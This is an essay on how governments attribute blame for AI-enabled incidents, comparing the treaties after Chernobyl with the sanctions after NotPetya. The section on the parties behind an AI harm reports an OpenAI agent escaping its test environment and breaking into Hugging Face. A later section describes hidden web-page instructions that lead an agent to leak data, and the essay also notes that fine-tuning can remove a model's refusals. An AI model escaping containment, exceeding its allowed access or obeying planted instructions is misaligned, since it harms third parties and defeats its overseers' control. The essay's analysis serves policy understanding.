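# Blaming a rival after an AI incident: state attribution and the choice between cooperation and retaliation

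## What does it mean to blame a state for an AI incident?

When a technology causes harm across a border, governments sometimes agree on common rules and sometimes punish a state they hold responsible. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. Within five months, governments from both sides of the Cold War had adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive computer program that Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The United States and its allies responded with public accusations and sanctions.

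Governments now face the same choice over harms done with artificial intelligence. In November 2026 the European Commission confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that had forced it to shut down several applications, and Italy and Switzerland warned of autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). In the same weeks, Canada found intruders in its own government networks. Its officials spoke of "threat actors" with AI-enabled tools but named no state in the statements that Help Net Security reported. Naming one would have required several judgments that people usually lump together as "blame".

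### Three kinds of attribution

Attribution means deciding who is responsible for an act. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (Kastelic, 2022), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that investigators can attribute a cyber operation to a person or group, to a computer system or to a state, and that attribution at one of these levels may reveal little about the others.

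Technical attribution means finding which machines, accounts, models and people caused an incident. Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state is behind it. Legal attribution is the set of rules for when an act counts as a state's under international law. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, makes nearly the same distinctions but calls public attribution "political". "Public" is more exact, because keeping quiet is also a political decision. A government may tell the suspected state or its own allies in confidence whom it believes responsible (private attribution), or it may suspect a state and choose not to name it (deliberate non-attribution).

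An invented case shows how much the three can differ. Suppose an AI system shuts down the cargo computers at a port in Arden, and suspicion falls on Arden's rival, Brask.

In one version, Arden's investigators complete the technical work, tracing the attack to a rented server, the account that paid for it, and two employees of a private security firm in Brask. But Arden is in the middle of trade talks and says nothing in public, and its lawyers cannot show that the firm acted on Brask's instructions. In another version, the investigators have barely started when Arden's prime minister accuses Brask on television. Allies may act on this public attribution, although nobody yet knows whose server it was and she may be wrong. In a third, Brask admits in confidence that a unit of its army ran the operation, and offers to pay for the damage. An army unit is an organ of the state, so the law treats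 what it does on duty as Brask's act even if the soldiers exceeded their orders. Arden takes the money and keeps the secret, and its investigators never find out which AI model the soldiers used or how it got in.

The third version needs a confession, and states rarely confess. Without one, legal attribution relies on technical findings, which Chen and colleagues say legal and political assessments often build on. Lawyers need facts, but a minister can accuse a state without them. Canada's official position, reproduced by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, is that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution. Researchers at interface, a European technology policy think tank, observe that states typically direct public attributions at their adversaries. An outsider may therefore learn as much from a public accusation about the accuser's foreign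 relations as about the incident.

The legal question still matters because it limits what the accuser may do next. International lawyers distinguish retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful (expelling diplomats, for example), from countermeasures, which would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's breach. According to Kastelic, countermeasures must not involve force, must be reversible as far as possible, and must be proportionate to the original wrong. Chen and colleagues add that a public accusation cannot by itself justify them. In the second version of the story, Arden could send Brask's ambassador home the same evening, but it could not lawfully suspend a treaty obligation towards Brask until it had shown that the attack broke international law and was Brask's act.

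Kastelic warns against assuming that a state is responsible because an operation came from its territory. Even an operation's mere origin in governmental infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence", according to a passage in *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, that *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites. Intruders can route an attack through somebody else's machines and leave false clues. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that tying an attack to a state is a legal and political problem even where the technical problem is tractable.

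### The parties behind an AI harm

Unlike a traditional hacking case, which has an attacker, a victim and perhaps a sponsor, an AI harm can involve half a dozen parties in as many countries, and the word "Chinese" or "American" may apply to only one of them.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can take the instruction "find a way into this network", make a plan, run programs, read the results and try something else. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents do this with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, are available for anyone to download, alter and run. The company behind a closed model keeps those numbers on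 machines it controls, so it can log what customers do and cut them off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are in circulation, and Casper and colleagues describe its safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

The operator is the person, group or state that runs the AI system in the incident, and is the party closest to the harm. The operator chooses the goal and the target, and usually holds the account the system runs through.

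The next party is the maker of the surrounding tool. A model only turns inputs into outputs, so to act it needs software, called scaffolding, that passes its output to a web browser or command line and feeds the results back. Whoever wrote the scaffolding may have no connection to the model or the attack.

The model developer is the organisation that trained the model. Someone else may have altered the model before it reached the operator, most often by fine-tuning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Fine-tuning can teach a model medical vocabulary, but it can also teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

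Hosting companies rent out the computers that run models, or store the code and weights that others download. A host that serves a model to paying customers may have the only records linking an attack to an account.

Finally, the state can be blamed in three different ways. Its own organs may have run the operation. It may have instructed, directed or controlled the private people who did. Or it may have had no part in the act but neglected due diligence, its duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states.

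Different parties fill these roles in the case of ARTEX, an attack tool that spread in the autumn of 2026. The open-source software uses a language model to probe networks for weaknesses largely by itself. The European Union's computer emergency team reportedly detected it in the campaign against the Commission, and Microsoft has reported its use by hackers linked to China and by hackers linked to North Korea, according to Help Net Security. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so each operator connects one, which can be Chinese or American, and its developer has denied responsibility for crimes that others commit with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Knowing that an intruder used ARTEX therefore does not narrow the suspects to one government.

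The AI model used in an attack is no better a clue to which state is responsible. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek, a Chinese model. But groups linked to Beijing also used Claude Code and ChatGPT, which are American, and the researchers could not always tell which model an attacker had used.

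One company can also hold more than one role in an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts the companies involved into deployers, who use a system under their own authority, providers, who put it on the market under their own name, and upstream providers, who supplied the part that failed or did the harm. Its coding rules also count a provider as the deployer when it is testing its own unreleased product. Something close to this happened in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was both the model's developer and its operator. Even so, *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face could see only the attack, while OpenAI could see only odd behaviour inside its own evaluation. The source became clear when the two investigations were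 brought together.

Legal work on how these parties should share the blame has mostly dealt with companies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a case in which separate companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it, and a user then does the damage. Modelled on American law on cleaning up polluted sites, its proposal would make each contributor liable for its share and require any contributor claiming a smaller share to prove it. If somebody downstream removes the safeguards, liability should shift from the developer towards the deployer and the user. European law already shifts duties in a similar direction. As *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains, a deployer who substantially modifies a system becomes its provider.

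A developer that publishes a model's weights, knowing how easily others can remove the safeguards, may deserve blame for carelessness, but that does not make its government responsible. A minister who blames Beijing because a Chinese firm trained the model needs separate evidence that the Chinese state ran, ordered or culpably tolerated the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* similarly separates three findings about AI-initiated cyber operations: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. None of these findings entails another.

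### Source and intent are separate questions

A government that knows which state an incident came from still has to decide what kind of incident it was. A rival-implicating incident is one whose harm people publicly link to a state that the victim regards as an adversary. A no-fault incident is one that nobody accuses an adversary of causing on purpose, although someone may still have been careless. An incident can be both, because people can link the harm to an adversary without claiming that the adversary intended it. The term "no-fault" obscures this overlap because it conflates who is responsible with whether anybody meant the harm.

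Chocron and colleagues, who write about tracing agents, sort harms by the operator's intent. A fraudster who uses an agent to target pensioners causes intentional harm. A firm whose badly configured price-checking agent overwhelms another company's servers causes unintentional harm, though they stress that classifying harm as unintentional doesn't settle how severe it is or whether the firm is responsible for it. For disputes between states, it helps to divide unintentional harm into reckless and accidental. Harm is reckless if the operator knew of a serious risk to others and took it anyway, and accidental if the operator neither wanted the harm nor knowingly took such a risk.

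Whether an AI incident is deliberate depends on what people intended. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and an innocent company's agent reads them and starts leaking data, the incident is deliberate even though the company meant no harm. Its source is the criminal who wrote the instructions.

The other question is which state, if any, people link the harm to, whether through its army, its companies or its territory. Combining the answers to the two questions gives nine cases, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

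| | Rival state | Friendly state | No state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A rival's army sends an agent to disable a power grid | An ally's spies use an agent to read a ministry's mail | Criminals use an altered open-weight model to rob banks |
| Reckless | A rival's intelligence service releases self-spreading code that runs far beyond its target | An ally's company ignores warnings and tests a hacking agent behind weak barriers | A hobbyist knowingly leaves an agent with dangerous permissions running unattended |
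| Accidental | An agent escapes from a careful laboratory in a rival state | An ally's software agent misreads its task and deletes a hospital's records | An untraceable agent with a faulty stopping rule floods a public service with requests |

Rival-implicating incidents fill the whole left-hand column, provided the link to the rival is public. Read literally, the term "no-fault" is so broad that it covers every cell except the top left, including bank robbery and an ally's espionage. The reckless and accidental cells under "Rival state" therefore belong to both categories.

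Mistakes are most likely in those two cells, because a victim observes what an agent did and has to infer what its operator wanted. An agent that escaped from a rival's laboratory can leave the same traces as one the rival sent. The column also depends on which country is judging, since one country's ally is another's adversary.

Chernobyl meets the definition of a no-fault incident, since no Western government seriously claimed that Moscow had blown up its own reactor on purpose. But there was never any doubt that the reactor was Soviet, so in this table the disaster belongs under "Rival state" when seen from Washington or Bonn, and under "Friendly state" when seen from Warsaw, then a Soviet ally. Its row is also open to argument, because the operators had switched off safety systems to carry out a test on a reactor with serious design flaws. NotPetya belongs under "Rival state" too, and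 Moscow was again blamed, but this attack was deliberate towards Ukraine and at least reckless towards everyone else it hit. The presence of a rival therefore cannot by itself explain why treaties followed Chernobyl and sanctions followed NotPetya.

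## Why did Chernobyl lead to treaties?

Western governments blamed the Soviet Union by name within days of the Chernobyl explosion, and the American delegate was still doing so when the conference that adopted the treaties opened. But their main complaint was that the Soviet government had stayed silent after the explosion, a problem it could fix by sharing information.

### From the explosion to the treaties

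Reactor 4 exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986, during a test of its electrical equipment. The Soviet leader, Gorbachev, later wrote that a caller told him at five that morning that the reactor was intact, and that nobody in Moscow understood until the evening that it had exploded. Even by his account, Moscow then kept quiet for two more days. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. Staff there ruled out a leak of their own, and Swedish diplomats began questioning Moscow. That evening Soviet television broadcast a four-sentence announcement, reproduced in RFE/RL's *Breaking the News*, which mentioned an accident, a damaged reactor, help for the injured and a government commission, but not radiation.

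On 2 May the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, criticised Moscow for withholding news of the accident for at least two days, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The American secretary of state, George Shultz, held that international law obliges states to warn others promptly of pollution that may cross a border, according to Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. On 5 May the leaders of the Group of Seven, a club of large industrial democracies, issued a *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986) at their summit in Tokyo. They wrote that every country with nuclear power owes others prompt and complete information about accidents, and that the Soviet Union "did not do so in the case of Chernobyl". In the same statement they offered medical help, defended nuclear power and called for an international convention on reporting accidents.

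Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May. He said that nine people had died and 299 were in hospital with radiation illness, and he proposed an international early-warning system (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Urges A-Plant Warnings*, 1986). He also called Western news coverage and government statements "a mountain of lies" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Says the 'Worst Is Over,' Blasts West 'Lies'*). The White House replied the same day that his charges were unfounded and that his suggestions deserved "the most serious consideration" (Reagan Library, 1986). In a draft reply held by the same library, American officials noted that his proposals closely resembled those made at Tokyo.

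The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear materials to weapons, handled the drafting. Its director general, Hans Blix, visited Moscow in early May, and Soviet officials agreed to supply information for an inquiry. Blix later told delegates that government experts had written two draft conventions in four weeks of July and August, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). From 25 to 29 August, more than 500 specialists from 62 countries heard Soviet engineers explain the accident. The agency's member states met in special session on 24 September and adopted both conventions on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion.

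### What the conventions require

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) closely matches the complaint made at Tokyo. Under Article 2, a state that has a nuclear accident must "forthwith" notify the states that the accident may physically affect, directly or through the IAEA, and tell them what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send them any information it has that would help limit the harm.

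Under Article 1, the duty arises when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border, or could cross one, in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. The duty applies whether or not the state was at fault. Article 5 requires the state to report the cause, along with details such as the composition and height of the release, the weather forecast and the protective measures under way, but an "assumed" cause is enough. A government can therefore comply in full without admitting that it did anything wrong.

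Neighbouring countries badly needed that kind of data in 1986. Blix told the special session that Britain and Sweden judged milk unfit to drink at 2,000 becquerels of iodine-131, Austria at 370 and the West German state of Hesse at 20. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

The duty to notify is loosely defined. The text gives no deadline in hours and no radiation threshold, so the state with the accident makes the first judgment about whether its release matters abroad. Article 6 requires that state to answer requests for further information only "as far as is reasonably practicable", and no inspector checks whether it has reported everything. Under Article 11, disputes over the treaty can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both when it joins.

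The duty to notify largely excludes nuclear weapons. Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including military reactors, which Blix welcomed because it makes no difference to a neighbouring country whether fallout comes from a civilian or military source. But nuclear weapons are not on the article's list. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside the list but are not required to. At the session, the United States promised to voluntarily report any other nuclear accident that might have radiological effects across a border, and Britain promised to report accidents at its military installations.

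Under Article 2 of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state may ask any other party for help, whether or not the accident began on its own territory. The other party must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it has no duty to agree. The requesting state directs the work on its own soil (Article 3) and may have to pay for it. Under Article 7, a helper deciding whether to offer help for free must consider, among other things, where the accident began and the needs of developing countries.

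Article 10 of the Assistance Convention, titled "Claims and compensation", covers only damage done in the course of giving help. If a foreign crew wrecks a building while decontaminating it, the state that invited the crew generally cannot sue them and must deal with claims by others. Neither treaty entitles a farmer abroad to compensation for having to pour away contaminated milk, and neither sets safety standards for reactors.

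### Why blame gave way

Nobody accused Moscow of wanting the explosion, and its first victims were Soviet. Thirty-one plant staff and emergency workers died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people. The Tokyo summit allows a rough comparison with a case in which leaders did allege intent. The seven leaders who issued the Chernobyl declaration there also issued a statement on terrorism that singled out Libya as a sponsor. American officials had pressed for economic sanctions, but the French foreign minister said these had no support in Europe. The Los Angeles Times described the Chernobyl declaration under the heading "No Harsh Language". Libya was also far weaker than the Soviet Union, so intent was not the only difference between the two cases.

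Lack of intent is only a partial explanation, because the Soviet Union deliberately kept silent about the accident. Western governments could have punished that silence, but the grievance went away largely because Soviet conduct changed. The Soviet engineers who came to Vienna in August gave a longer and franker account than their audience had expected. A month later the British energy secretary, Peter Walker, told the special session that the Soviet Union had supplied the facts "rather than concealing the facts out of national pride". He added that its honesty would help other countries make effective safety policies.

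Western governments also had their own nuclear power programmes to protect. According to the American energy secretary, John Herrington, the world's 382 operating nuclear power plants generated about 15% of its electricity. Walker said that giving them up would be catastrophic for energy supplies. Blix observed that an accident anywhere could change attitudes to nuclear power everywhere. Japan, which hosted the Tokyo summit, had the words "radiation" and "concerns" removed from a draft of the leaders' statement to defend its energy policy, The Japan Times (2017) reported from declassified diplomatic records. A government that dwelt on Soviet negligence could expect voters to ask about the safety of its own reactors, and a treaty gave it a way to reassure them.

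Austria shows the limits of this explanation. Its voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, so it had no nuclear industry to protect, but its government was among the first to propose conventions on notification and assistance. Austria wanted to be warned of any future accident. It also wanted much more than it got, including binding safety standards that IAEA specialists would verify.

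The Group of Seven had called for a reporting convention nine days before Gorbachev spoke, but the two sides could hardly have agreed so fast if he had rejected the idea as an insult. In a letter to Blix, Gorbachev (1986) went further than the seven leaders had. He endorsed conventions on notification and mutual assistance, and suggested more money for the IAEA and some international verification of safety. He also counted 152 earlier accidents worldwide that had released radioactivity at nuclear plants, presenting Chernobyl as the worst case of a common problem. He had selfish reasons too. President Reagan left Tokyo believing that Gorbachev was almost desperate for a superpower summit to repair the damage to his image, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Gorbachev tried to attach a ban on nuclear tests to the safety proposals, but the Americans took up only the safety proposals.

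Finally, the drafters could build on existing IAEA guidelines. The Group of Seven asked for a convention "moving forward from the relevant IAEA guidelines", and the preamble of the assistance treaty refers to the agency's work on guidelines for mutual help in emergencies. Herrington said that the United States had first proposed the idea behind that treaty some years earlier, and that the notification treaty would require no change in American policy. The guidelines help to explain why drafting took only four weeks, and perhaps why the treaties go no further. The governments had no such text on binding safety standards and did not agree about them. West Germany asked for mandatory rules, while Walker thought an international inspectorate impossible because reactors and languages differ too much.

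The United States cooperated without forgiving the Soviet Union. Herrington told the same session that it would have been unnecessary "if one country had not failed to meet its international responsibilities", then announced that the United States would sign both conventions. In August a joint American and Soviet committee on civil nuclear energy had met for the first time in eight years.

### Why no state claimed compensation

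Fallout cost farmers and governments across Europe a great deal of money, but no state brought a claim against the Soviet Union. States had little legal basis for one. Kiss's *State responsibility and liability for nuclear damage* restates the general rule that a state owes reparation when it breaks an international obligation. Damage alone does not establish a breach. Treaties can impose liability without fault, as the Paris and Vienna conventions of the early 1960s did for operators of nuclear plants, but the Soviet Union had joined neither.

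Lawyers found three precedents for claims against the Soviet Union. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in the Corfu Channel that had damaged British warships. Arbitrators made Canada pay for fumes that a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had sent into the United States. The Soviet Union itself had paid Canada after a satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canadian territory in 1978. But experts told the Los Angeles Times in May 1986, for its article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, that crucial differences between these cases and Chernobyl made the prospects of compensation slim. One difference is that Albania had accepted the court's jurisdiction and Canada had agreed to arbitration. In the satellite case, a 1972 treaty made the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. After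 Chernobyl, claimants had no such treaty and no court that could hear a case against the Soviet Union without its consent.

Governments also lacked facts. Malone notes in *The Chernobyl Accident*, a study of state responsibility, that the world did not know the precise sequence of events for months. A government trying to prove carelessness in May would have been guessing. A breach based on Shultz's argument about prompt warning would have been easier to prove, but the claim would have covered only the damage that an earlier warning could have prevented.

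Reciprocity may have mattered as well. If a country with reactors had won damages from Moscow, its neighbours could have used the precedent against it. It is hard to show that this was decisive, but the requests governments made in September are consistent with it. West Germany's delegate, Walter Wallmann, wanted a worldwide liability system on the principle that the polluter pays. Walker wanted a binding regime of compensation for nuclear accidents. Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, called the existing law "very inadequate" and asked for negotiations. None of the three asked for compensation for Chernobyl itself. Gorbachev had agreed with Kohl in an exchange of letters that financial compensation should receive more attention in future, but this committed him to nothing over Chernobyl.

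### How the experts changed their account

While diplomats negotiated the treaties, the official explanation of the accident mostly blamed the control room staff. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA's director general, gave this explanation in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which was submitted to the special session.

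Chernobyl's reactors, a Soviet type called RBMK, used graphite to keep the chain reaction going and water to cool the fuel. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that drive the reaction. Steam absorbed fewer, so when the water boiled, the reaction could speed up and make more steam. Other effects outweighed this feedback at high power, but not below about a fifth of full power.

The operators meant to run their test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, but they let the power drop too far and could bring it back only to about 200, a level at which the rules forbade continuous running. To hold it there, they pulled out most of the rods that absorb neutrons and restrain the reaction. They had also switched off automatic systems that would have shut the reactor down. When the test began, steam built up, and Soviet experts calculated that power reached 100 times its normal maximum within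 four seconds. The advisory group attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with features of the reactor that amplified them.

This account spared Soviet reactor designers the worst of the criticism. It also suited Western nuclear spokesmen, who had an anxious public to reassure. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error and stressed how different their own reactors were. The advisory group had warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

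Six years later the group revised its 1986 account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Its members recalled that they had originally found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives. Since then two Soviet commissions had produced new evidence, and the group now said that design features had "a primary influence" on what happened. According to the reactor's design documents, steam would slow the reaction, but in ordinary operation it could speed it up. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. Below each absorbing rod hung a length of graphite, with water beneath it. As a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there, so in some conditions an emergency shutdown could begin by adding power. The operators had little chance of seeing the danger in time,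 because the computer that calculated how much control they had left was about 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

In his foreword, Blix also pointed to poor communication between designers, operators and regulators and to unclear lines of responsibility. According to the IAEA's summary of the new report, the group did not clear the operators of blame and stood by its general conclusions of 1986. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised version repeated errors about how the cooling water behaved.

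Both versions implicated the Soviet state, which owned the plant, employed its staff and designed its reactor. The second was considerably worse for it, but came out about a year after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, when the treaties had long been in force. Governments had chosen their response based on an account that the accused state had largely supplied.

### What came later

The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, because it needed only three states' consent and three gave it on the first day, according to an IAEA circular. The assistance convention followed in February 1987. Agreements that would have placed heavier burdens on governments took longer. In 1988 a joint protocol linked the Paris and Vienna liability conventions, so victims in a country belonging to one could claim under the other.

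Governments did not conclude a general treaty on the safety of civil power stations, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. No international inspectorate enforces it, and it works mainly through national reports that other parties review, an approach similar to Blix's 1986 proposal that governments examine one another's safety programmes. The parties reaffirm in the preamble that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation.

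In 1997 governments amended the Vienna liability convention, raising operators' minimum liability from 5 million dollars to, in general, 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. They also created the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a fund-sharing scheme that did not come into force until 2015. Thirty years after the explosion, Suttenberg (2016) wrote that the liability rules work reasonably well when an accident's damage stays within one country but are much less clear about who pays when it crosses a border.

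## Why did NotPetya lead to sanctions?

Western governments learned most of what they knew about the Chernobyl accident from the Soviet Union, the state they blamed. Russia has denied responsibility for NotPetya, so its accusers had to build their own case. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia more than seven months after the attack. Both governments treated the attack as part of a hostile campaign against Ukraine, whatever the attackers had intended for victims elsewhere.

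### The attack and its cost

On 27 June 2017, the day before a public holiday in Ukraine, computers there began to seize up and display a ransom demand. The attackers had hidden the NotPetya malware in an update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms used to file Ukrainian taxes. Ransomware attackers normally scramble a victim's files and sell the key to recover them. The NotPetya attackers had no way to supply a working key, and most researchers concluded that the ransom demand was a disguise for sabotage.

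The malware copied itself from machine to machine inside each victim's network, using stolen passwords and an exploit that the American National Security Agency had developed and lost. A multinational with one office in Ukraine could therefore lose computers on other continents. Fortune (2018) reported that the Danish shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of machines and estimated the cost at up to $300 million. In Pennsylvania, the hospital network Heritage Valley lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 press release *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. Prosecutors counted nearly $1 billion in losses at just three victims: Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug maker.

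The usual figure for the worldwide damage is $10 billion. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior National Security Officials on Treasury Sanctions* (2018), an American official put it at "$10 billion and more" without explaining the calculation. Two years later, CyberScoop's coverage of the criminal charges gave $10 billion as an upper limit.

ESET, a Slovak security firm, estimated that 80% of the damage fell on Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). That share probably describes infected machines rather than money. Maersk and the three victims cited by prosecutors together lost about $1.3 billion. If those losses were part of the 20% that fell outside Ukraine, Ukraine would have lost at least $5 billion, nearly 5% of its yearly economic output.

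### From accusation to indictment

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within a week of the attack. Its Western partners waited until 15 February 2018, when Britain accused the Russian military and the United States followed within hours. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark joined them at about the same time. The White House promised "international consequences", but an official would not say what they would be, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

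Four weeks later, on 15 March, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Russia's military intelligence agency (the GRU), its Federal Security Service (the FSB) and six people linked to the GRU. Officials said this was the first use of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017. The sanctions froze any property these parties held under American jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with them. But the United States had already sanctioned both agencies and four of the six people in December 2016, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, so only two of the six people were new. Most of the other new names that day belonged to an organisation that had run fake American social media accounts during the 2016 election.

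At the briefing, a reporter asked what assets Russian intelligence services had in the United States, and an official declined to discuss it. Dark Reading's *Trump Administration Slaps Sanctions on Russian Hackers, Operatives* called the sanctions "mostly symbolic".

The European Union took longer, partly because it had no sanctions designed for cyber-attacks. In April 2018 its member governments condemned NotPetya without naming a culprit. In May 2019 they created a regime that lets them freeze the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyber-attacks, ban those people from entering the Union and forbid Europeans to give them money. They first used it on 30 July 2020, three years after the attack. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) lists six people and three organisations, but the only entry that concerns NotPetya is the GRU's Main Centre for Special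 Technologies, also known as Unit 74455. The asset freeze presumably had little effect, since a military unit is unlikely to keep much money in European banks, but CCDCOE's *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones* welcomed the step as "braver" than naming and shaming.

When the Council of the EU set up the sanctions regime, it specified that a listing "does not amount to" attributing an attack to a state, a decision that each member government makes for itself. The EU therefore listed a Russian army unit, including its street address in Moscow, without formally blaming Russia.

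In October 2020, more than three years after the attack, American prosecutors announced charges against six officers of Unit 74455 and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. The charges included computer hacking, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so in practice the charges made foreign travel risky for the six men. No court has tested the evidence at trial.

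### Why governments treated the damage abroad as hostile

Much of the harm outside Ukraine was probably unintended. The malware also infected computers in Russia, which Moscow cited as a sign of its innocence, but those infections are equally consistent with the attackers losing control of the malware. Some researchers think the spread was deliberate. Craig Williams, of the security research team at the technology company Cisco, told Wired in 2018 that the attackers meant to warn foreign firms against doing business in Ukraine.

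Governments could call the attack hostile because whoever released NotPetya plainly meant to cause harm. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in its east since 2014. In its sanctions listing, the European Union also holds Unit 74455 responsible for attacks that cut off parts of the Ukrainian power grid. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the White House called NotPetya part of "the Kremlin's ongoing effort to destabilize Ukraine".

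American officials also treated the loss of control as an offence in itself. At the March briefing, one of them said that malware that spreads "recklessly without bounds" violates every expectation of proportionality and discrimination, meaning that an attacker should limit the damage and spare bystanders. The official said this was true whatever Russia's reason for using the tool in Ukraine. On that view, Russia could not excuse the damage to Maersk by saying it had been aiming at Kyiv. European rules led to a similar result because the Council wanted its sanctions to focus on wilful attacks, and NotPetya's creators had released it on purpose, wherever it ended up.

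NotPetya was also one of several American accusations against Russia. The Treasury's sanctions announcement mentioned election interference, intrusions into American energy networks and the nerve agent that had poisoned two people in Britain earlier that month. Officials had promised consequences for NotPetya in February, but they delivered them in a package named mainly for election interference. NotPetya alone would therefore probably have brought a lighter American punishment, though it is hard to say how much lighter.

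### Was it war?

Britain's defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, responded to NotPetya by announcing "a new era of warfare". Such language could cost companies money if their property insurance covered malicious software but excluded war.

Mondelez, an American food company, claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, for damage from NotPetya. In June 2018, less than four months after the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack, Zurich refused to pay. It cited a policy exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Mondelez sued in Illinois, and the companies settled in October 2022 without disclosing the terms.

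Merck, an American drug maker, put its losses at about $1.4 billion, and its insurers relied on similar wording. The New Jersey courts ruled against the insurers without deciding who launched NotPetya, so the insurers did not have to prove what governments had asserted with little published evidence. In December 2021 a trial judge ruled that a policyholder would reasonably have read the exclusion as referring to traditional warfare. An appeal court agreed in May 2023 that it required some kind of military action. The judges held that an attack through a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers did not qualify, even if a government was behind it. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

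In August 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members that, from the end of March 2023, new cyber policies must exclude the most serious state-backed attacks and specify how the parties would establish who was responsible. Under some model clauses written for that market, this depends mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located has blamed another state. Companies may therefore lose their cover if their own government accuses a rival.

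### Rules without a treaty

In 2015, experts from twenty countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. Another is that states should consider all relevant information when an incident occurs, including the difficulty of attribution. A successor group failed to agree on a report in June 2017, days before NotPetya. No treaty followed the attack, but governments kept working on common rules.

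In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two competing forums, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. Both produced consensus reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the 2015 norms, while the American and European sanctions stayed in place. In December 2024 the member states adopted a binding convention on cybercrime that Russia had proposed, but it deals with criminals rather than with what states do to each other. In July 2025 they agreed to create a permanent forum.

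France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. The governments, companies and civil society groups that support it promise, among other things, to prevent cyber activity that causes indiscriminate harm, a description that fits NotPetya. Supporters face no penalty for breaking the promise. Russia and China did not join, and the United States joined only in 2021.

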